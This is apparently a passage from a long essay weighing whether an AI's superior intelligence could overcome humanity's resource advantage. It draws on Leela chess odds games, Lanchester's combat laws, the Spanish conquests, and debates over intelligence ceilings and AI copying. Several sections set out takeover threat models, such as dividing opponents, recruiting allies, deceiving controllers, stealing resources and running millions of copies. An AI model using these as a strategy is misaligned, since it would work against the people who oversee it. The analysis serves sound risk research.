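Suppose David starts with 1,000 times Charlotte's resources and both reinvest everything. If her resources grow by 10% a year and his by 5%, she catches up after about 150 years. If hers double every year while his still grow by 5%, she catches up after about 11. In general, if David starts with R times Charlotte's resources, and hers multiply by c each year and his by d, she catches up after ln R / ln(c/d) years, so a lasting advantage in growth eventually makes up for any initial lead.

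But this assumes that David leaves her alone. He could use one per cent of his resources to stop her, and that would be ten times everything she owns. Charlotte's chances therefore depend on how much skill matters in a direct contest against someone with far more resources.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, argues that greater skill would count for a great deal. It says humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if there were as many chimpanzees as humans. It also compares fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, because we can predict that he will win without being able to predict his moves. But the more intelligent side doesn't have fewer resources in either comparison, since humans have guns and Carlsen starts with a full set of pieces.

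### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A strong club player has a rating of around 2,000, most grandmasters are near or above 2,500, and the very best players are above 2,800. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

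In chess, a player can give a much weaker opponent "odds" by starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* With a rating of about 1,100, titotal had an estimated one in 1.3 million chance of winning from an equal start, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points under the Elo rating formula. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

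Stockfish is not the best test of how far skill can make up for fewer resources, because it chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will reply well. A player who is far behind does better to set traps. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random breaks even in the long run. Winning requires exploiting the opponent's habits, and a perfect opponent could punish the attempt.

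Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its open-source engine for odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 an ordinary Leela network playing without a knight lost to the grandmaster David Navara by six wins to two, with two draws. In December, with the same handicap, a network trained specially for odds games beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, by six wins to one, with seven draws. Most of the improvement probably came from the engine's greater skill at playing with fewer pieces. The specialised network also beat Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to two in longer games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

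Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on his home computers, has reported many of the later results. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes how Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, drew a match of very fast games at queen odds and lost blitz matches at knight odds and at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a slow tournament at rook odds, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz contest in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Jeffery Xiong won the contest's prize, while several other grandmasters and nine international masters scored below 50%.

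| Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's time for the game, plus time added per move | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 30% of 10 games |
| Liang, 2024 | Knight | Fast games, many at 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 68% of 14 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 83% of 18 |
| Joel Benjamin (rated 2,473), 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 44% of 8 |
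| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 88% of 16 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 68% of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2,714), 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 75% of 59 |
| Players in Jerusalem (average 2,166), 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 71% of 31 |
| Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 41% of 34 |

The best evidence on the size of the handicap comes from Benjamin, a former US champion, because he played Leela many times at each level of odds, always with 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that he scored 94% at queen odds and 28% at rook odds. At knight odds he had one win, 14 draws and 62 losses, or about 10%. Putting these scores into the Elo formula suggests that Leela played at about 2,850 without a knight, 2,640 without a rook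 and 2,000 without a queen.

By the usual values, in which a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9, each side starts with 39 points of material, not counting the king. Leela started with 8% less material than Benjamin at knight odds, 13% less at rook odds and 23% less at queen odds. Leela beats every human from an equal start, but it lost most of its games to Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster, when it started with about three quarters of his material. The usual values are only a rough guide at the start of a game, but chess does not show that enough skill can overcome any shortage of resources.

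Extra thinking time further reduces the value of skill. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,910 in blitz against top grandmasters but only about 2,320 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook, or 2,600 when it gives up a knight. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that more time helps the weaker player much more than the player giving odds. A player with an extra rook can win by avoiding serious mistakes, which is easier with more time.

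Leela depended on those mistakes. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. Drawing was easier. In the forum thread where Kaufman reported Nakamura's match, an amateur rated about 2,080 on Lichess posted three draws at rook odds. He blocked the position and then, in the longer games, moved his king back and forth for dozens of moves. Similarly, humans who wanted to prevent a takeover would only need to keep control, which may be much easier than defeating the AI.

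These results have some weaknesses. The people who run the bots published most of the results, the matches were short, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Leela also played at blitz speed, on a single home computer that ran up to 12 games at once, so it might do better with more computing power.

### Why chess flatters skill

Chess is unusually favorable to skill. Both players see the whole board and know every legal move, so the better player can calculate far ahead without worrying about hidden forces or bad luck. Each side also makes only one move at a time, however many pieces it has, whereas a country with twice as many soldiers can use them all on the same day.

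The losing player in a chess game also cannot get help, whereas people resisting an AI could use other AI systems. The rules of the 2026 contest barred anyone suspected of using an engine. A grandmaster with an extra rook and Stockfish would win easily. Grace argues that an AI should be compared with humans who have the best available tools, and that the gap between them may be small for important tasks that leave time to use those tools.

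Practice also matters. By December 2025, Leela's odds bots had played over a million games, and their operators regularly removed openings that had led to losses. An AI attempting a takeover could run simulations, but it could not fail at a thousand real attempts to find out which plan works.

Chess understates how far skill can make up for fewer resources, because a player can't invent new pieces or win over the opponent's. AISafety.info's argument depends on the space of strategies being large and complex, and the real world has more room for surprising strategies than a chessboard. However, the side with more resources also gains options that chess doesn't allow, such as firing a missile at an AI's servers, which one passage in the LessWrong discussion of titotal's experiment describes as hard to outthink.

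### Numbers and quality in battle

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of how numbers and quality trade off in combat. Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which a single fighter on each side puts enemies out of action. If everyone can fire at the other side at once, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

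dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers therefore wins, a result known as Lanchester's square law. A force outnumbered ten to one must be a hundred times as effective per fighter to have an even chance.

Numbers count twice because a larger army both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of equal quality until one side has nobody left, the larger force loses only 400 and wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. Equal trades also hurt the weaker side in chess, which is why Leela avoids them when it starts with fewer pieces. Kaufman explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

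Lanchester's linear law applies when each fighter can face only one enemy at a time, as in a sword fight in a narrow pass, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. In that case aA − bB stays constant, so a force outnumbered ten to one needs only ten times its enemies' quality to match them. A force outnumbered 10,000 to one needs 10,000 times their quality under the linear law, but 100 million times under the square law.

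Real battles do not clearly follow either law. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) notes that an early study by Engel found a reasonable fit between calculated and actual American casualties on Iwo Jima, but that later studies gave less support. Johnson's *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (1990) found that most tests had gone against the square law. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on the institute's own data that could not establish the square law and could not really establish the linear law either.

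Part of the difficulty is that very different models can fit the same battle. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that the square and linear laws fitted those battles about equally well, and neither fitted them particularly well. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a single square-law battle with constant effectiveness. A series of three such battles fitted the data, but a model with constant casualties fitted just as well.

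*How Important are Superior Numbers?* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) found a clearer pattern in the American Civil War. The ratio of the two sides' losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of the troops they effectively engaged, so a side with twice as many troops in action suffered about half as many losses as the other. This is close to what the square law predicts for the troops actually fighting, but large armies often fail to get all their troops into action. Kirkpatrick concludes that a force's total numbers matter less than its ability to engage the enemy and inflict losses.

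A clever commander can take advantage of this by dividing the enemy, which can be worth more than a large advantage in fighting ability. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 10,000. Under the square law, the smaller army needs a hundred times the enemy's quality for an even chance if it fights everyone at once. If it fights ten separate groups of 1,000, destroying each before the next arrives, it needs only ten times the quality. If the enemy arrives in a hundred groups of 100, equal quality is enough.

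A small group of AI systems would have very little chance of winning an open war against united human armies, unless it had implausibly better weapons or could multiply its numbers. Its chances would be better if it could keep most of its opponents out of the fight or get some of them to fight on its side.

### How a few hundred Spaniards defeated empires

In an essay for AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes the best-known historical argument that small forces can make up for having fewer resources. His examples are Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who won power over large parts of Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean trade in the early sixteenth century.

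According to Kokotajlo, Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, with more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned and conquered it the following year.

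Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him and had an army of about 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards captured Atahualpa in an ambush, collected a huge ransom and executed him anyway. They took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533, but needed about four decades to put down all resistance.

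Afonso commanded Portuguese forces that usually numbered about a thousand. Between 1506 and 1513 he captured several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean to try to control its trade. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if it has only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, knows little about its opponents at first and is divided by internal quarrels. An AI might therefore not need godlike abilities to take over. He presents his historical cases as suggestive, not as proof of anything about AI.

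The most common objection is that disease helped the conquistadors win. Smallpox reached Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, it was as important as military resources and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. In Peru, an epidemic was under way when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage before smallpox mattered, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success.

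Disease probably made both American conquests much easier, though it cannot explain them alone. An empire that lost 90% of its people would still vastly outnumber the invaders, but its strength could fall further than its population. If an epidemic kills generals and officials, the empire may be unable to use the soldiers who survive.

Local allies weaken the comparison of 500 men against an empire more, because Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's side in the decisive battle. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Many of the allies, including the Tlaxcalans, already resented Aztec rule, and Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. Without those divisions, the small invading forces could not realistically have won.

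For Kokotajlo's purposes, though, recruiting allies was part of the skill. Robert Clive did something similar in Bengal in 1757, when he won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers after the opposing commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to betray his ruler. So the Spanish were not the only small outside force to decide a local struggle, but the strategy works only where such a struggle exists.

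All these men also had support from home, and Afonso received more reinforcements than Cortés or Pizarro. Kokotajlo says that the reinforcements were a small part of what Spain and Portugal could have sent, and that Cortés had to fight other Spaniards. But the conquerors' ships, steel and gunpowder came from European societies, and Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. An AI acting against its developers' wishes might have no comparable support, unless it stole resources or deceived the people who controlled them.

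Kokotajlo denies that he chose only successful cases. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and he expected to find a third conqueror, looked for one, and found Afonso. These successes prove that small forces can win, but finding another one does not show how often such attempts fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took several hundred men to Florida, and only four of the roughly 300 who marched inland are known to have survived. Afonso also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals.

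### Were the conquerors unusually intelligent?

Nobody measured the intelligence of Cortés or Pizarro, and their biographies give little reason to think they were exceptionally intelligent. An encyclopedia article, *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, describes Cortés as a son of minor nobles who left the University of Salamanca after two years. Pizarro probably never learned to read. Both may have been exceptionally good at judging people and exploiting conflicts, which would count as intelligence in the broad sense, but historians infer these abilities mainly from the success of the conquests.

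Kokotajlo thinks innate talent is an unlikely explanation, because too many exceptional commanders would have had to come from one small region at the same time. He credits technology and strategic cunning, and attributes the cunning mostly to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast.

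To show that technology alone was not enough, he imagines 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training, and doubts that they could have conquered Mexico. He is probably right, but these warriors would have differed from Cortés in more than cunning. They would have belonged to an existing side in Mexican politics, whereas Cortés was an outsider whom several sides hoped to use. That position may have helped him as much as his judgement did.

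The conquistadors are therefore better evidence about technology, experience and position than about intelligence. Kokotajlo suggests that an intelligence advantage might give an AI the same benefits as experience. This might be partly true, since a system trained on human writing would know a great deal about past conquests. But the explorers who starved among well-fed local people show that general ability can be a poor substitute for practical knowledge, and human governments can read the same histories as the AI.

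Atahualpa had no reason to expect that 168 visitors would kidnap him in front of his army. A government today could at least anticipate that an AI might deceive it. Japan's leaders had a similar advantage in the 1850s, when the United States sent warships to demand access to their ports. They knew that Britain had recently defeated China, and Japan went on to modernise and keep its independence.

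The knowledge would help less if humans were divided. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover could begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, and end with the advisers in charge of the winners. The Tlaxcalans had a good reason to accept Spanish help against an old enemy, and Spain broke its treaties with them only after that enemy was defeated.

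## Can the human pattern be extended to minds far above the human range?

The people in the evidence so far, from Swedish conscripts to Cortés, all had brains of much the same design. Believers in an AI takeover can therefore answer the whole argument from geniuses by saying that people are too alike for their differences to show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do.

The best-known version of this reply is in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), where he objects to the everyday scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" up to Einstein. His own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and continues far to the right. He places the village idiot and Einstein almost together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most in minor genetic adjustments. When the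 cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

### How wide is the human range?

The diagram conflates three distances: how much two brains differ in design, how much they differ in performance, and how much work engineers would need to do to get from one level to the other. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes how people often infer from it that if only imperceptible changes separate the least intelligent human from the most intelligent, AI development should cross the human range very quickly.

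AI Impacts rejects this inference for a convincing reason. Breaking a random part of a machine can ruin its performance while leaving its design almost unchanged, but that does not make a better machine easy to build. Harmful mutations likewise impair brains in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that people would differ noticeably in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the best brains. We can therefore infer little from similar anatomy about how wide the range of human performance is.

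Grace argues from chess that the human range is wide. She puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. The human range is five times as wide as the gap below it if the lower figure is right, but narrower than that gap if the upper figure is. Her estimate relies on guesses from a question-and-answer website, so it is only weak support for her argument.

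Human ability also seems to vary widely outside games. AI Impacts cites the physicist William Shockley's finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Training, motivation and better projects could explain part of that gap.

These comparisons all look at the space below humans, but a takeover depends on the space above them. The human range could be wide compared with what lies below it, as Grace argues, and still be narrow compared with what lies above, as Yudkowsky argues. In chess we can see a little of the space above humans. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and by 2020 the best engine was rated 3558. If the human range starts at around 800, engines had extended it by about a third. This comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

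A narrow human range could also make intelligence look more dangerous. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people differ only slightly in reaction time and can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet he thinks such small differences help determine who becomes rich, does leading research or succeeds in politics. If he is right, a very large difference in ability might have enormous effects.

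Small differences between people may have large effects because of the rules they compete under. An election or a university place goes to whoever ranks highest, so a slight lead can win as much as one twice as large. If these rules explain the large effects, the pattern need not continue beyond the human range.

### How long did AI take to cross it?

If the human range were narrow in engineering terms, AI should have crossed it quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program with a beginner's rating to 1957 and the first with a higher rating than any human to 2006. AI Impacts made similar estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), a strategy video game. AI Impacts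 (2020) found a much faster crossing in ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent cases. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts with PhDs scored 65% in late 2023 and the best AI model scored 39%, but AI models were ahead within about a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but people had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language within the human time limit.

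| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, before 1961 | Above the best human, 1994 | More than 33 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, about 1998 | High professional level | About 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 |
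| GPQA | 39% correct, late 2023 | Above experts with PhDs | About 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal, 2024 | Gold medal, 2025 | 1 |

The games are evidence against AI crossing the human range quickly, and Yudkowsky has since written that he was wrong about how long the crossing would take. Progress in the recent cases looks much faster. Margondai and colleagues find that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes progress in many fields from about secondary-school level towards expert level.

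But the old and new figures measure different distances. The chess figure starts with beginners, whereas the Olympiad figure starts with a silver medal, which is already beyond almost everyone. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person. Some benchmark questions also leak into training data and inflate the scores. The Olympiad results are more trustworthy because the problems were new and the organisers certified the gold-medal score.

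A system can also be above the human range on some tasks and below it on others, in which case it has no single position on Yudkowsky's line. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests that computers may seem to spend years at human level because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. Margondai and colleagues' review gives a similarly mixed picture. In a comparison from 2025, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Newer agents may have reversed the second result. In the figures for 2026, robots managed only 12% of real household tasks.

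How much more computing power it takes to cross the human range also depends on the method. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of computing power. At that rate, going from 800 to 2882 by hardware alone would take at least 35 doublings, or about 34 billion times as much computing power. She very roughly estimates that human brains would gain about 300 points from a doubling in size. A method that improved that fast would require about seven doublings, or about 120 times as much computing power.

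Grace's estimate for brains relies on a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation (SD) of about 10%, so a doubling is roughly 7 SD, which would correspond to a little over 2 SD of intelligence. She calls these correlations problematic, and no healthy adult's brain is twice the average size. The estimate therefore assumes that a pattern among ordinary people continues far outside their range, which is what the two sides dispute.

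### Three curves that look alike among humans

How quickly AI becomes more capable is a separate question from how much power the extra capability brings. The answer to the second question depends on the curve relating power to intelligence, and human data cover only its low end.

Let z be the number of SDs by which an agent's intelligence exceeds the human mean, and measure power on a similar scale, with 0 for the average person. Here are three possible curves for expected power:

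- Straight: 0.3z
- Flattening: 1.5(1 − e^(−0.2z))
- Accelerating: 1.5(e^(0.2z) − 1)

All three start at 0 with a slope of 0.3, so they are nearly identical for people close to the average and separate slowly at first.

| z | Straight | Flattening | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.5 | 80 |

At z = 2, the curves differ from the straight line by less than 0.15. People with the same intelligence differ from each other far more than that, since a correlation of 0.3 leaves a spread of about 0.95 SD around the average. This scatter would hide the difference between the curves and the line from anyone who compared a few geniuses with a few ordinary people.

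At z = 20, the conclusion depends entirely on the choice of curve. On the flattening curve, the agent would be more powerful than about 93% of people, which would not make it a threat to anyone. On the straight line, it would be nearly as powerful as the most powerful person alive, who was at 6.3 in the earlier calculation. The accelerating curve puts its power at 80, far beyond the range of any ranking of humans.

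Large samples can reduce the scatter. With perfect measurements, the average power of about 330 people at z = 2 would usually be enough to tell the flattening curve from the straight line. Real measurements are imperfect, and changing the units can change the curve's shape. Earnings might rise in a straight line with test scores when researchers rank people by income, but much more steeply when they measure income in euros.

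Even if we knew the curve perfectly within the human range, we would not know its shape above that range, because it could change direction there. The curve in the Finnish earnings data gets steeper near the top, which is mild evidence against an early plateau among humans. But we cannot infer from those data what happens four times as far from the mean as any reliable test covers.

The figure of 20 is also only a label for "far above us". IQ isn't defined that far out, since a bell curve would put only one person in about 4 × 10^88 there, and the observable universe has fewer atoms than that. We need reasons based on the tasks themselves to choose between the curves.

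### Reasons to expect diminishing returns

In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, the political blogger Curtis Yarvin argues that the smartest people alive already have most of the benefit that intelligence can give. He thinks an infinitely intelligent machine would be more useful than they are, but would have nothing like the near-magical powers that takeover stories depend on.

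One of his reasons is that an AI can influence people only through messages they would act on. A system administrator ignores a strange line in a computer log, however brilliant its author, but pays attention to an email from the boss. He is right that the administrator's psychology limits what the AI can achieve. But fraudsters already succeed with emails that seem to come from the boss, and the limit does not show that humans have found the most effective messages.

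Yarvin's better point is that intelligence can't fully make up for missing information. He borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which people try to work out the length of the Emperor of China's nose without having seen it. A very intelligent machine could study portraits and the DNA of relatives and make a better guess than the others, but the emperor's doctor would always get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

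Yarvin applies this to hacking and argues that infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding the requests that give an intruder control of a server. A commenter replied with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that sat for years in open-source software on millions of systems. Anyone could have found it by reading the code, so people missed it because they lacked insight. Yarvin's argument works for facts that someone has to go out and gather, such as an enemy's secret plans, but much less well for facts that can be deduced from public information.

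In chaotic systems, tiny errors grow rapidly, so even good measurements help only a little. Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than humans can. If forecast errors doubled every two days, for example, measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. If politics and war behave this way, a superhuman planner would soon face events it had not predicted, just as human planners do.

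Some problems are too large to compute exactly. When the number of steps doubles with every item added, a machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that the mathematics of hard problems is a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence, a word with no technical definition.

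Experiments take time as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that machine learning researchers often wait days for results, whereas benchmarks give quick feedback. If a project's time were 60% thinking and 40% experiments, a mind that thought instantly would finish only 2.5 times as fast. It could do better by choosing more informative experiments, but a drug trial would still have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

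### Where is there headroom?

Grace considers this question task by task. She sees little room for improvement where humans already come close to the best possible result, as in solving a Rubik's cube reliably, or where they have already captured most of the value. For example, a fork may be 95% as good as a fork can be, so even a superhuman designer could improve it only slightly.

Grace expects much more room for improvement on human performance where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would far outdo them at arithmetic. She suspects that people also think about many abstract subjects using mental abilities that evolved for something else. When she reasons about economies, for instance, she seems to use her intuitions about water.

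AISafety.info adds that evolution could not plan ahead, and that a human head has to fit through the birth canal. An AI can fill a warehouse, so there is little reason to think that human brains are close to the best possible minds. But this shows only that better minds are possible, not that they would do better at every task. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a far more intelligent player can only draw against a person who plays correctly.

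Headroom can also run out at a level nobody knew in advance. Programs overtook the best human draughts players in 1994, and by 2007 researchers had solved the game, so no program could play it any better against a perfect opponent. AI Impacts knows of no such limit yet in chess. Persuasion and military strategy, the abilities that matter most to a takeover, have no rating scale comparable to Elo, so estimates of their headroom are guesses. Grace guesses that there is a lot.

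### Approximation, compounding and contests

Branwen answers the argument from hard computation by attacking its assumptions one at a time. The first is that problems need exact solutions, which they seldom do. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the number of cities grows, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.

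This example also supports the sceptics. If an ordinary computer program already finds a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a superintelligence could shorten that route by at most 0.05%. With good approximations, a hard problem need not stop an AI, but the AI also has little room to do better than humans with good software.

Protein folding is a better example for Branwen's side. The technologist Ramez Naam had cited it as a problem so hard that extra computing power brings little progress. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later avoided that difficulty with a cleverer method, predicting the shapes of many proteins by learning from known examples instead of simulating the physics of folding. Still, a commenter on LessWrong's *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that computational complexity remains a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it is measured for approximate answers to typical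 cases.

Branwen's second reply is that small advantages add up. He compares Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a chess engine that had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we ignore draws, that becomes a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game would win about 84% of 101-game matches.

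Repetition helps the stronger side only if the weaker side keeps competing on the same terms. A company competes for customers every day, so a slightly better manager can pull ahead over the years. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second attempt. Compounding can also be slow. An investor who earns 1 percentage point a year more than a rival needs about 70 years to double their wealth relative to the rival's.

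His third reply is that only relative skill matters in a contest. A runner who is faster by a fraction of a second wins the gold medal, and a general only needs to be better than the opposing general. So diminishing returns in absolute performance matter less, because an AI that can predict its opponent's next move does not need to predict the weather a month ahead. Grace agrees that AI could probably beat humans in such contests, but adds that winning does not make the prize any bigger.

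This is the most persuasive of the three replies, because a takeover would be a contest. But Leela's losses at queen odds showed that the other side's resources still matter.

### Thresholds

All three curves in the example are smooth, but the real one might jump. An ability that improves steadily can have almost no effect until it reaches the level that some important task requires, and a very large effect after that. Slate Star Codex compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent, but once it existed, engineers could make a far bigger one just by adding more hydrogen.

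Towards Keeperhood (2024) argues in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* that such jumps begin near the top of the human range. On this account, Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet he achieved far more, and his brain did not need three times as much training as theirs. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because credit for a discovery goes to the person who makes it first, and other physicists were already close to parts of special relativity. With a few more years, they could have closed some of the gap between his published work and theirs.

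The threshold believers discuss most is the point where AI can do AI research as well as the best humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers it fairly likely that AI will get there within the coming years, and expects the total research capability of AI systems to keep growing by many orders of magnitude afterwards. An agent past this point could raise its own z.

Naam doubts that AIs designing more intelligent AIs would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. If designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as them, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, producing a mind 100% as intelligent, and then obtain more computing power to go further. His reply shows that the AI's successor need not be less intelligent, but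 it leaves open how difficult each further improvement would be. Grace observes that technology has long helped to improve technology without explosive growth, so expecting a sudden takeover requires evidence that the feedback loop is fast.

The power an AI gains by crossing a threshold also depends on who else crosses it. The first AI to find a new way of breaking into computers would have a great advantage if its rivals were years behind. If several companies' AIs could do this within a few weeks of each other, defenders could use their own systems to find and fix the same flaws.

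## What could AI systems do that a human genius cannot?

The curves relating power to intelligence describe one agent at a time, and a human genius is one agent. Von Neumann had a single brain, needed sleep and had to explain his ideas to colleagues in words. Whoever controls an AI system can run many instances of it at once, run them faster than human thought, and let them pool what they learn, even if no instance is more intelligent than a person.

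### Why copies are cheap

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Anyone with the file of weights can then run as many copies of the model as their chips allow.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one instance of it, because training involves so much text. Models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. A model that uses N weights for each token needs about 2N arithmetic operations to write one and about 6N to learn from one, because learning also means working out how to correct the weights. If a developer trains the model on 20 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation could later be used to write 60 trillion. At the rate people think, writing that many would take roughly a million years of full-time work. The model's size doesn't change this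 result, because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this gap to argue that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, and assumed that it would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The amount of computation used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount again to run about 300 million copies, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, for a year.

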